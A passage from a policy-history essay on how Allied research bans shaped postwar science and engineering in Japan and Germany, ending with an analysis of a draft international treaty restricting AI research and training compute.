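The historian Takashi Nishiyama has made the strongest case for them. In his talk *From Kamikaze Aircraft to the Bullet Train* (2003), he called the body of the Shinkansen "essentially a wingless airplane" and said that its designers had worked independently of Western influences. His later article, *Cross-Disciplinary Technology Transfer in Trans-World War II Japan*, treats the engineers' move to the railways as pivotal and argues, through comparisons with Germany, that social and political conditions kept wartime knowledge inside Japan. A review of his book *Engineering War and Peace in Modern Japan* largely praises it but objects that he often attributes events to "culture" without saying what he means by it.

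The historian Yasushi Satō re-examined the research on vibration and rejected the common contrast between a navy skilled in theory and a railway that had learned by trial and error. In Sawai's summary, Satō argues that the railway institute already did plenty of academic research, but its conservatism kept the results from reaching the people who designed vehicles. Matsudaira's group was more willing to use any theory or experiment that would solve a practical problem, and its example gradually changed the institute. Sawai broadly agrees, and adds that the institute could change because some of its existing staff were receptive to the new approach. On this view the newcomers mattered a great deal, but more for how they worked than for what they knew. The history of Carter's theory supports Satō, since it had provided the basic explanation of hunting in 1916 and railway engineers had hardly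 used it.

Railway engineers also made many of the decisions that shaped the Shinkansen. Hideo Shima, who led its development, began researching fast long-distance electric trains near the end of the war. He set up the study group on bogie vibration in December 1946, according to *JNR's Choice of Traction System* (Inayama 2001). He also pushed for trains with motors along their whole length instead of a locomotive at the front, and two earlier Japanese trains showed that this worked. He told a World Bank official that the Shinkansen combined only proven technologies. The bank lent money for the line, so Shima had a reason to play down the risks, but the earlier trains support his claim.

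Nishiyama's claim that the designers worked independently of the West looks too strong. *Development History of Carbody Contour of Railway Vehicles* (Matsuoka, Fukuhara and Suzuki, 2023) credits both the aeronautical engineers and technology from other developed countries with making Japanese trains lighter and faster.

Railways could hire aircraft researchers without a ban on aeronautics, as Britain's did. In the early 1960s, British Railways faced more and more derailments of short freight wagons, the same problem that Matsudaira had studied. It formed a research team led by Wickens, a specialist in aircraft vibration from the aerospace industry. But Japan's railways had hired such people about fifteen years earlier, and in much larger numbers. Japan probably built the Shinkansen sooner because of the ban and the collapse of its armed forces, though Shima and his colleagues might well have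 built a fast electric line anyway.

### From fighters to violins and rockets

Hideo Itokawa took a less direct route. He led the design of the Hayabusa, the Japanese army's most successful fighter, according to Physics Today. Japan's space agency, JAXA, quotes his reaction to the ban in *The End of the War and the San Francisco Peace Accord*: "I felt my very existence had become zero." He turned to acoustics, including research on violins, and then to medical electronics, where he built an instrument for recording brain activity and worked on electronarcosis, which uses electric current to make patients unconscious.

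When aircraft research became legal again in 1952, former aeronautical engineers rushed into work on jets, but Itokawa had lost interest in aircraft. In January 1953 he went to the United States for six months to present his medical instruments, and there he found a new book, *Space Medicine*. He reasoned that if doctors were already studying the human body in space, rocket engineers must be well ahead. Back at the University of Tokyo, he persuaded younger colleagues to work on rockets. The group held its first official meeting in February 1954 and, together with its partner companies, received 3.3 million yen that year. In April 1955, according to the University of Tokyo's *Pencil Rocket*, the group test-fired a rocket 23 centimetres long. A much larger rocket that grew out of this work put Japan's first satellite into orbit in 1970.

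If this account is right, the ban changed Itokawa's career, because the medical work it pushed him into took him to America and to the book. But he might have come to rockets anyway, as aeronautical engineers in several countries did in the 1950s. The story also comes mainly from Itokawa, who told it after he became famous. In *Dr. Rocket*, Wijeyeratne (2020) describes Itokawa's followers as "strategically trimming or spinning his career where necessary". Wijeyeratne says Itokawa formed the rocket group in 1952, while Physics Today says the group was experimenting with miniature rockets in the late 1940s, when such work would very likely have been illegal. The accounts from JAXA and the university are more detailed and put the start of the experiments in 1954 or 1955, so the earlier dates are probably mistakes.

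Some engineers went back to jets after the seven-year ban, but Matsudaira did not and stayed at the railway institute for 24 years.

### Physics without cyclotrons

Japanese physicists lost their cyclotrons in November 1945, and the occupiers forbade nuclear research but mostly left theorists alone. Japan did very well in theoretical physics after the war. Hideki Yukawa founded an English-language journal, *Progress of Theoretical Physics*, in 1946 and won the Nobel Prize in 1949. Shin'ichiro Tomonaga published work on the interaction of light and matter that earned him a share of the 1965 prize.

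This success began before the ban. Yukawa published his prize-winning theory in 1935, and Tomonaga worked out the basis of his during the war. The ban may have steered some students towards theory, but so did poverty, since theorists needed little more than paper and foreign journals.

Cosmic rays were the closest substitute for an accelerator. They are fast particles from space that physicists can study on a mountain with modest equipment. The laboratory of Yoshio Nishina, Japan's leading nuclear physicist, had been observing them since the 1930s. In 1950 a newspaper's grant paid for a small hut for Japanese physicists on Mount Norikura, and three years later the hut became an observatory shared by the country's universities. Nishina spent much of his time running the company that replaced his institute, which supported itself partly by making penicillin. By 1952 the company had a small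 new cyclotron, after Japan's experimental nuclear physicists had gone about seven years without one.

German physicists made similar choices under a more lenient law. Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had both worked on Germany's uranium project, developed theories of turbulence, partly while the British were holding them in England in 1945. Heisenberg also worked on superconductivity and on cosmic rays, the subject of a book he had edited during the war. In both countries the bans mostly led physicists to spend more time on interests they already had, which made it easy for them to return.

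### Catching up after 1952 and 1955

Nine former aircraft companies resumed production in Japan in 1952, according to Noguchi. Japan first flew a jet in August 1945, a week before it surrendered, and the next jet of Japanese design, a trainer, did not fly until January 1958. During the ban, the world's air forces had switched from propellers to jets, so the returning engineers had to learn a largely new subject.

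Ritter estimates that aviation research employed more than 10,000 people in Germany in 1944. After the war, most of the large wind tunnels were taken out of the country or stood idle, but some theorists found legal work that kept their knowledge current. Hermann Schlichting, an aerodynamicist in Braunschweig, published a textbook in 1951 on the thin layer of air that clings to a moving surface, and engineers around the world still use later editions.

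German aviation research resumed before the ban ended. The aerodynamics institute in Göttingen reopened in 1953, and the rocket engineer Eugen Sänger returned from France in 1954 to head an institute for jet propulsion in Stuttgart. West Germany's new air force still had to start with foreign aircraft, and German factories built the American Starfighter under licence in the early 1960s. An experimental German jet, the VJ 101C, flew in 1963 and broke the sound barrier the next year, about a decade after American fighters first did so in level flight.

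Germany's delay in nuclear engineering was a little longer. A German company began planning a reactor in November 1954, six months before the occupation ended. The first large reactor of German design started up at Karlsruhe in 1961, four years after the American-supplied reactor at Garching. Britain had started its first reactor in 1947 and France in 1948. Ritter mentions the general euphoria after the first international atomic conference, in Geneva in August 1955. Governments there released much information that they had kept secret, which must have helped latecomers catch up.

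The bans explain only part of these gaps. Germany had failed to build a working reactor during the war, and afterward it had no air force to order jets until the mid-1950s. Physics Today's *German Science* (1951) lists other damage: scientists who had died or emigrated under the Nazis, wartime isolation, bombing, and the Soviet removal of laboratory equipment and trained staff. It mentions the Allied prohibitions only after these losses.

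### Who is missing from the career histories

Successful engineers write memoirs, and companies and institutes publish histories of their achievements. People who never worked as engineers again leave far fewer records. Noguchi shows how large this gap is. He took the names of Japanese military engineers from memoirs and histories and looked for them in company directories from around 1960 and in histories of the railway, car and aircraft industries.

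| Group | Named in the histories | Traced after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Naval aircraft engineers with commissions | 203 | 57 |
| Civilian aircraft engineers, from the navy and from companies | 89 | 39 |
| Naval electronics engineers with commissions | 73 | 32 |
| Civilian naval electronics engineers | 17 | 12 |

Most of the aircraft officers Noguchi traced became university professors or worked for the defence agency and the armed forces. The civilians mostly went to car companies or back to aircraft. But nearly three quarters of the aircraft officers remain untraced. Someone who ran a shop, taught in a village school or died soon after the war would not appear in a company directory. The sources Noguchi searched also over-represent people who rose to senior posts in particular industries, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of engineers used their skills again.

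Mechanics and draughtsmen are missing too, as are the students who would have studied aeronautics if the occupiers had not banned teaching it. The ban may have affected those students most, since an experienced engineer could return to aircraft work in 1952, but someone who had trained as a chemist instead was unlikely to switch.

Career histories also do not show what people would have done without a ban. *The Department for Arms Production of the University of Tokyo* (Donzé, 2011) follows Tamotsu Aoki, a professor who specialised in torpedoes. After the war his department dropped arms and took up precision engineering, and he worked on improving Japanese watches. He might have moved into this work without a ban, since in 1933 he had helped found a school that trained watchmakers and in 1938 he had published a book on watchmaking.

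Most of the aircraft engineers would have lost their jobs even without the ban, because Japan no longer had an army or navy to buy aircraft. The occupiers restricted electronics less, yet most of the electronics engineers whom Noguchi traced also moved from weapons to civilian products, joining companies that made electrical goods. Beyond the effects of defeat, the ban probably closed off civil aviation and university research, where some aircraft engineers could otherwise have stayed in their field.

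To measure that effect, a historian would need to trace everyone on complete staff lists from before the surrender, both for aircraft engineers and for a similar group whose subject stayed legal, such as marine engineers. Noguchi thought in 2006 that research on Japan's former military engineers had barely begun and many of the records had already disappeared.

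## What the limits changed over decades

Government budgets give a rough measure of how much military research Japan and Germany did as countries, which career histories cannot show. The longest consistent series of research budgets comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects them from its mostly rich member states.

### Defence's share of government research money

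*Table 1.3.3*, compiled by the German research ministry (BMFTR), gives total and civil research budgets from the OECD's March 2026 data. The difference between the two is the defence research budget. The table below averages the yearly defence shares.

| Years | Japan | Germany | France | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1989 | 5% | 11% | 35% | 46% | 65% |
| 1990–1999 | 6% | 10% | 31% | 39% | 57% |
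| 2000–2009 | 4% | 6% | 23% | 27% | 46% |
| 2010–2019 | 3% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 44% |
| 2020–2024 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 12% | 49% |
| 2024 alone | 3% | 8% | 8% | 16% (2023) | 53% |

The Japanese figures begin in 1988, the British ones end in 2023, and the German ones cover only West Germany until 1990.

Older figures are less complete but show the same ranking. A British minister's answer in Hansard (1981) put the defence share for 1979 at 11.6 per cent in West Germany, 35.4 per cent in France and 48.5 per cent in the United States. During the 1960s the American, British, French and West German governments all increased their spending on defence research, while Japan did not.

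In the 1980s, West Germany and Japan spent a much smaller share of their research money on defence than the three countries that had occupied western Germany. The gap between Germany and France has since nearly disappeared, mainly because France's defence share fell from 40 per cent in 1990 to 7.8 per cent in 2024. Germany's share in 2024 was 7.6 per cent. That year Germany budgeted about $4.9 billion for defence research, Japan $2.8 billion and France $2.2 billion, adjusted for price differences.

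Some of the change comes from how the figures are calculated. France's defence share dropped from 22 per cent to 7 per cent between 2009 and 2011, and France changed how it recorded research money in its ministries in 2010. The American share fell nine points in 2000, which also looks more like a change in definition than in policy. The Japanese figures understate defence research because they leave out military procurement contracts. Japan's share fell in 2020, although its defence research budget did not, because the government sharply increased civil research spending.

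Government budgets also leave out research that companies fund themselves. According to OECD (2026), business accounts for 73 per cent of all research spending in its member countries. If a German company developed a gun sight with its own money, that spending would not appear in the table.

The most recent figures suggest that German law did not hold the defence share down. Germany's defence research budget rose by about three quarters between 2023 and 2024, while the 1990 treaty, the Basic Law's article on weapons and the War Weapons Control Act stayed the same.

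### What both countries could build

A country that obeys a ban on a weapon can still gain the ability to build it quickly, which is called latent capability. Neither Germany nor Japan has made nuclear weapons, but both learned to make the material for them, which is usually the slowest step. Enrichment does this by raising the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing does it by chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes also have civilian uses.

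Germany has a large uranium enrichment plant at Gronau, near the Dutch border, which opened in 1985. It belongs to Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up under a 1970 treaty and that the three countries still supervise jointly. The plant's capacity is about 3.7 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. Enriching the uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, so Gronau could in principle supply several hundred bombs a year. Its operators would first have to reconfigure the centrifuges, and international inspectors and the two partner governments would be able to see them doing it.

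Germany also reprocessed used fuel, treating about 200 tonnes at a pilot plant in Karlsruhe between 1971 and 1990. The plant was on the site of the research centre whose founding contract confined it to peaceful purposes, and the contract allowed reprocessing because the purpose was peaceful. A commercial plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria never opened. The electricity companies abandoned it in 1989, after years of mass protest, when they could have the work done more cheaply in France. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, so its latent capability now rests almost entirely on enrichment.

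Japan's position is stronger. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, with about 8.6 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France, where Japanese fuel had been reprocessed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. By that measure, the stock in Japan alone would be enough for about a thousand bombs. Plutonium from power reactors can be used in weapons, though it is harder to make a reliable weapon from it than from plutonium produced for that purpose. Japan also enriches uranium at Rokkasho, in the far north of its main island, where it has been building a reprocessing plant since 1993. The plant's owner has postponed its completion more than twenty times.

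Japan has also built large rockets. The M-V, which flew from 1997 to 2006, burned solid fuel and weighed about 140 tonnes, more than the American Peacekeeper intercontinental missile. Armies prefer solid fuel because a crew can store a loaded missile for years and fire it within minutes. Japan's current main rocket, the H3, burns liquid hydrogen and would make a poor weapon. Japanese engineers have also brought capsules back from asteroids, which requires some of the same heat-shield engineering as a warhead. Germany has mostly built parts of Europe's Ariane rockets.

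Even so, Japan would probably need more than a few weeks to build a bomb. A Japanese government study that the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported in December 2006 estimated that a prototype warhead would take at least three to five years. Others have guessed less than a year. The lower estimates tend to be based on the available material and leave out warhead design, testing and the immediate risk of losing foreign uranium supplies.

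In 1969, two years after Prime Minister Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, a Japanese Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. The civil nuclear programme as a whole was not a disguised weapons programme, since Japan has little oil or gas and wanted the electricity. But the paper shows that a single policy could combine renouncing a weapon with keeping the means to make it.

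The occupiers restricted the research itself, but the limits that replaced their bans allowed enrichment, reprocessing and large rockets. Neither country has built a bomb, so by that measure the later limits have worked completely. They achieved much less in keeping the two countries far from being able to build one, since both could now do so much sooner than when the occupations ended.

### Other reasons for restraint

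The law may not explain the missing bombs and the low defence budgets, since countries without such a law had similar records. Several NATO members had defence shares in 1979 well below West Germany's 11.6 per cent, according to the same answer in Hansard: Canada at 7.8, Norway at 4.5, the Netherlands at 3.0, Denmark at 0.5 and Belgium at 0.1. Italy stood at 3.2, though its 1947 peace treaty had originally limited its weapons. West Germany was therefore doing a fairly large amount of defence research for an American ally without nuclear weapons. The countries with high shares were the United States, Britain and France, which had nuclear weapons.

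American protection is the most common explanation for a low defence share in government research budgets. The Aerospace Industries Association's *International R&D Trends and Policies* (1972) attributed Western Europe's reliance on the United States to treaty commitments and a lack of resources. The association represented American aircraft companies, which wanted more federal research money, so it had an interest in stressing how little the allies spent on defence and how much on competing for trade. Its explanation is still plausible, and the OECD figures give it some support, since neutral Sweden spent 26 per cent of its government research budget on defence in 1986. But South Korea, which had an American security treaty and American troops, spent 22 per cent in 1999. Protection seems to allow a low share without ensuring one, and a country that faces an enemy across a land border may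 want its own weapons anyway.

West Germany faced such a border too, and it paid for a large army. In 1963 it spent 6.0 per cent of its national product on defence, close to France at 6.5 and Britain at 6.8, while Japan spent 1.0 per cent (Hansard, 1973). So low military spending helps to explain Japan's research share but not West Germany's. West Germany bought or licensed many of its weapons from its allies, especially the United States, and left much of the research to them. Buying was cheaper than catching up, at least for the first generation of jets and missiles, and the research ban was one reason West Germany was so far behind.

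Cost mattered most in the nuclear case. A bomb programme needs warheads, missiles, submarines or aircraft, and a test site, and Britain and France spent heavily on all of them. Japan and West Germany could have afforded one by the 1960s, but neither needed one as long as American warheads seemed to deter the Soviet Union.

Export markets pulled researchers the same way. The Aerospace Industries Association thought Japan was the only major country that devoted almost all its research in the 1960s to civil work, particularly on goods it could sell abroad. Beyerchen argues that West Germany turned its constraints to advantage during the economic miracle. Allied rules had blocked many new technologies, but bombing had seldom destroyed more than a quarter of the plant in any industry, so German companies improved familiar products, such as chemicals, electrical equipment and machine tools, and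 exported them. By the 1980s exports made up a quarter of the country's national product.

If Beyerchen is right, exports are partly a result of the bans, so the two are not purely rival explanations. The Allies closed some fields for ten years, companies did well in others, and by 1955 there was less reason to return to the closed fields. But Germany had led in chemicals and electrical goods before 1914, and the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, would surely have pushed exports even without a research law. The ban probably strengthened a direction German industry would have taken anyway.

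Public opinion in Japan also restrained the government both on its own and through the law. After fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, more than 30 million people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. That reaction owed more to Hiroshima and Nagasaki than to any statute. But opponents of rearmament could later cite Article 9 and the Atomic Energy Basic Act, so a government that wanted a change had to argue against the legal text as well as the voters.

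In the 1970s, American non-proliferation diplomacy put direct pressure on both countries. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, and let it start only after long negotiations and under conditions. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, but in 1977, under American pressure, it announced that it would export no more reprocessing plants. American officials had leverage because both countries depended on the United States for security and, at the time, for much of their reactor fuel.

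Two countries are too few to show how much each of these causes contributed, particularly since all of them pushed in the same direction for most of the period. Other American allies in the same strategic position usually had low defence research budgets too, so the legal limits probably changed budgets less than they changed the conditions under which a government could ask for a nuclear bomb.

### Secrecy orders on American inventions

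Economists have learned more by studying interventions that affected some companies or subjects but not others. The closest to a research ban is a wartime programme in the United States. From July 1940 the American patent office could suspend an applicant's patent and order them to keep the invention secret, under threat of a fine or prison. It issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one application in twenty-five. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other subjects. Almost all the orders lapsed on 30 November 1945.

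Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of these applications in government archives, 6,353 of which became patents by 1979. He calculated the share of each company's wartime applications in a technology that had been ordered secret, then checked whether the company obtained any patents in that technology in each five-year period before and after the war. Companies with a high share were the treated group, and those with a low share were the comparison group. To keep the groups similar, he included only companies that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order.

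The more of a company's patent applications the government had sequestered in a technology, the more likely the company was to stop patenting in it, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small companies accounted for most of the effect, as did companies with no contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran much of America's wartime research. Sequestration took away a company's chance to sell its invention, but a company with a government customer could still earn money from the work.

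Gross also measured how secrecy affected later invention. Among companies without government contracts, secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret only for months, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, relative to open patents of the same year and class. Applications that officials had reviewed for secrecy and let through showed no such pattern, which suggests that the secrecy itself was responsible. The missing citations were concentrated among inventions filed three or four years later. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on work, after which inventors began building on the ideas again. The orders also kept the ideas from spreading, as the government wanted, and new technical terms from the secret patents spread through other patents and books only from 1945.

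These results suggest that about five years of restriction can redirect a company for fifteen years. That fits with the engineers who stayed in railways after aviation became legal again. Gross's explanation is that changing a research programme is expensive, and a company that has paid to move has to pay again to move back. The study also suggests that small organisations without a customer to fall back on are the ones that give up under a restriction.

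Gross's study has limits as evidence about bans. The orders restricted disclosure and sale, but companies could legally continue the research. They also worked in a functioning economy, with plenty of other subjects to turn to. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, though Gross doubts this was the main reason for the change, because large companies, which could have relied on trade secrets more easily, changed less. His main equation for companies also accounts for trends common to all technologies but not for trends specific to one. Demand for radar and synthetic rubber changed abruptly when the war ended, so a small company without government contracts might have left those fields even without secrecy orders.

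### The breakup of IG Farben

A study of occupied Germany casts doubt on the view that the Allies held German chemistry back. IG Farben had made 5.8 per cent of all patented inventions by Germans, and up to 16.5 per cent of those in chemistry. The Allies broke it up in 1952 because of its importance to the German war economy, splitting it largely along the borders of the occupation zones into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller companies.

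In *Competition and Innovation*, Poege (2022) used IG Farben's pre-war patents to calculate how much less concentrated each chemical technology would have been if the company had already been broken up. Before 1952, patenting moved in parallel in the technologies with large and small calculated reductions in concentration. Afterwards it rose strongly and lastingly in those with large reductions. Most of the increase came from German companies outside IG Farben, though its successors also patented more. Poege rated a patent's quality by how much it resembled later patents but not earlier ones. Average quality fell at first but recovered within a few years, so the rise was not just an increase in trivial patents.

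Poege's study measures the effects of IG Farben's breakup, not those of the research limits in Law No. 25. Its method is still useful here because it shows that German patents can be used to compare chemical subjects over these decades, while accounting for war damage, the dismantling of plants and the division of the country. However, Allied controls on chemical research lapsed between 1951 and 1955, the same years in which the breakup took effect. If the subjects that IG Farben had dominated were also the ones that needed Allied permission, some of the increase could come from chemists returning to work that was no longer controlled.

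The Allies broke up the company to weaken it, but the industry ended up with more research than before. Removing one dominant organisation may give its rivals a reason to enter the field.

### The boycott after the First World War

The third study is about scientists' isolation. The First World War cut them off from journals and colleagues in enemy countries, and afterwards Allied scientists kept Germans and Austrians out of international conferences and the new international scientific unions until the mid-1920s. In 2018, the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger published the main study of this break that uses a comparison group. They compared scientists in fields that had relied heavily on the best foreign research before 1914 with scientists in fields that had relied mostly on research from home.

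After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in the leading journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The boycott also harmed the countries that imposed it, because British and French scientists had depended on German research.

This is good evidence that cutting a country's researchers off from others damages their work even if every subject remains legal. It does little to show the effects of banning particular subjects. During the occupations, German and Japanese scientists were isolated and restricted at the same time, so a careless comparison would mistake the effects of missing journals for effects of the law. *The Reorganization of the Structure of Scientific Research in the Postwar Period*, the Japanese education ministry's (MEXT) own history, attributes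 Japan's scientific lag to the long blockade of scientific materials. It adds that extreme shortages made meaningful research difficult after the surrender, but does not mention the bans.

### How to measure the effect of Law No. 25

Nobody seems to have published a comparison-group study of Law No. 25, even though its schedules sorted applied research into banned, licensed and unlisted fields that could serve as the groups. Historians could count the papers that German scientists published in each field before, during and after the controls, then compare the changes across fields. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

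For field f in year t, let Y be the number of papers. The equation would be:

ln Y(f,t) = a(f) + d(t) + b₁·Banned(f)·During(t) + b₂·Licensed(f)·During(t) + c₁·Banned(f)·After(t) + c₂·Licensed(f)·After(t) + e(f,t)

The term a(f) accounts for the usual size of each field, and d(t) for anything that affected all German science in a given year, such as hunger, bombed buildings or the currency reform of 1948. Banned, Licensed, During and After equal 1 when the description applies and 0 otherwise, and e(f,t) is what the equation doesn't explain. The logarithm (ln) turns differences into percentages, so large and small fields can be compared. The numbers of interest are b₁ and b₂, the effects while the law was in force, and c₁ and c₂, the effects that remained afterwards.

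Suppose the counts, which are invented, came out as follows.

| Fields | Papers a year, 1925–1932 | Papers a year, 1946–1955 | Papers a year, 1956–1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Licensed | 300 | 120 | 270 |
| Unlisted | 500 | 250 | 500 |

Papers in the banned fields fell by 80 per cent, from 200 a year to 40, but the ban accounts for only part of that fall. The unlisted fields fell by half, so without a ban the banned fields might have been expected to produce about 100 papers a year. Their actual output was 60 per cent lower. In the equation, b₁ = ln(40/200) − ln(250/500) = −1.61 + 0.69 = −0.92, and e^(−0.92) is 0.40, or 40 per cent of the expected output. The licensed fields produced 120 papers where 150 would have been expected, a loss of 20 per cent. In the final decade the unlisted fields had recovered fully, while the banned fields were still 40 per cent short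 and the licensed fields 10 per cent short.

The subtraction is valid only if the ban did not affect the unlisted fields, but it probably did, because aerodynamicists who turned to hydraulics or meteorology published in those fields instead. If they wrote 30 of the 250 papers in the unlisted fields, those fields would otherwise have produced 220. The expected number of papers in the banned fields would then be 88, and the estimated loss would fall from 60 to 55 per cent.

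Counting emigrants changes the estimate more. If German specialists in the United States, France and the Soviet Union wrote another 30 papers a year on the banned subjects, output by Germans anywhere was only 30 per cent below expectation, compared with 60 per cent for output in Germany. The 60 per cent figure measures disarmament, while the 30 per cent figure measures how far the research itself slowed. Much of the emigrants' work was secret, so even the 30 per cent figure would overstate the slowdown.

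Several other things happened to the banned fields in particular, and the equation cannot separate them from the law:

- The Allies recruited hardest among rocket, aircraft and nuclear specialists.
- They also removed wind tunnels and military laboratories, which an unlisted field such as botany did not have.
- The German armed forces, the main customer for much of this work, had ceased to exist.
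- Aviation and nuclear physics were growing quickly in other countries, so equal growth is the wrong expectation after 1945.

Comparing the same fields in Switzerland or Sweden would deal with the last of these. The researcher would calculate how the gap between banned and unlisted fields changed in each country, then subtract the Swiss or Swedish change from the German one. The researcher could also compare the occupation zones, since the British enforced the law more leniently than the Americans. But scientists moved between zones, partly for that reason, and the British zone had different institutes to begin with.

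The choice of starting years is also hard. The 1930s are a bad baseline because Hitler's rearmament inflated research in the fields the Allies later banned, and much of the work was secret. The years before 1933 avoid this problem, but nobody had yet discovered fission, and rocketry was barely a research field. Counting patents instead of papers would leave a gap in the middle of the period, because the German patent office was closed from 1945 until 1949. Finally, the schedules contained only a few dozen entries, and the law restricted whole fields rather than individual papers, so the estimate would have wide margins of error however many papers a historian counted.

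A Japanese version would need the comparison with unlisted fields even more. According to MEXT, academic work resumed in earnest only after the peace treaty took effect in 1952, which is also when the bans ended. Simply comparing aeronautics before and after 1952 would make a recovery in every subject look like an effect of lifting the ban.

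## Defining and checking a ban on dangerous AI research

The most detailed plan for banning AI research is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a commentary on each article. Scher and his colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could plausibly cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely, which might take decades.

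AI improves because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns. A treaty that limited only one would let progress continue through the other. The draft treaty therefore caps the size of training runs, in which thousands of chips process data to produce a model, and separately restricts research in Article VIII.

### What Article VIII would restrict

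Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computing power it needs
- ways of training a model across many scattered sites, or of evading the cap on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
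- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restriction covers every approach to AI, including machine learning, which is behind all of today's leading models. The draft allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or steering a robot, as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

An international technical body would administer the treaty, and its Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research, open it to the division's review, and stop anyone in their territory from doing "prohibited" research. The Allies had two similar classes in Schedules A and B of Law No. 25, but they published their lists with the law, whereas Article VIII leaves the division to decide which research belongs in which class.

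Countries would also have to refrain from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and from supplying chips for it. In restricting teaching and publishing, the draft is closer to SCAPIN-301, which banned lectures on aerodynamics in Japan, than to Law No. 25, which allowed a German professor to publish on turbulence. The list is long because prohibited research could be spread across several countries. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be in breach.

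Researchers could ask the division about borderline projects, much as Japanese laboratories could write to headquarters about work in a "doubtful category".

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, most of them American. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even in a private laboratory. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the government's power to issue secrecy orders on patent applications. Arms export rules restricted private work on cryptography until 1996. Biologists at the Asilomar conference in 1975 voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

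They cite the Alsos mission and Project Paperclip from the occupation of Germany, but not Law No. 25. Paperclip is an odd choice because it kept German rocket engineers away from the Soviet Union by paying them to build rockets for the United States. A treaty against superintelligence would fail if its members hired AI researchers to build it for them. Paperclip does support the narrower point that a government can influence what scientists do by employing them.

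### Old problems in the new definitions

Law No. 25 was strict about applied research and fairly lenient about fundamental research, while Article VIII permits applications and restricts general methods. Each approach suits its technology. In 1946, turning a discovery in aerodynamics into a bomber took years of engineering, during which an inspector could intervene. A better training algorithm may take only a few lines of code, and a developer can use it in the next model.

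The reversal creates a new difficulty because general methods often come out of work on particular applications. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a better way to translate text. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. An official applying Article VIII at the time could reasonably have approved the work as a translation project. Schrader's search for insecticides would have posed the same problem under Law No. 25.

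The draft does deal with accidental discoveries, which the Allies had not provided for. Article IX would require each government to set up a secure way for researchers to report and contain such discoveries. That might work when a finding's importance is obvious at once, but the transformer's importance took a few years to become clear.

The central phrases are also as vague as "wholly or primarily military" was. Nobody knows which line of research leads to superintelligence, so an official deciding whether a project would "materially advance" towards it would be making a forecast. Safety research could be especially hard to classify. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as a safety technique, but it also made language models far more useful. Article VIII does not mention safety research, so the division would have to decide how to treat a method that makes models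 both better behaved and more capable.

The power to rewrite the definitions would help, since a fixed list would soon be out of date. But that power can usually be used to loosen definitions as well as tighten them, and Japanese cabinets loosened the meaning of "peaceful" without even changing the text. The American and Chinese governments would have the most influence over any revision, and companies in both countries would ask for looser definitions.

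### Computing power as the new wind tunnel

Article III of Law No. 25 let officials judge fundamental research by its equipment, and the draft treaty is meant to do the same with AI chips. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Among openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

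Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

These numbers would work only while algorithms stay roughly as they are. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

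Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^24 operations when the treaty takes effect. If research continued at the threefold yearly rate, it would need 10^24/3^t operations after t years. The requirement would fall to 10^22 operations, which 16 unmonitored chips can perform in a week, when t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. At the sixtyfold rate, this would take about 1.1 years. The cap on training therefore depends on the research ban, which is much harder to enforce.

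In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms and expected AI's growing part in algorithm research to speed it up further, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said that a legal threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, although it expects that threshold to cover more of its own models.

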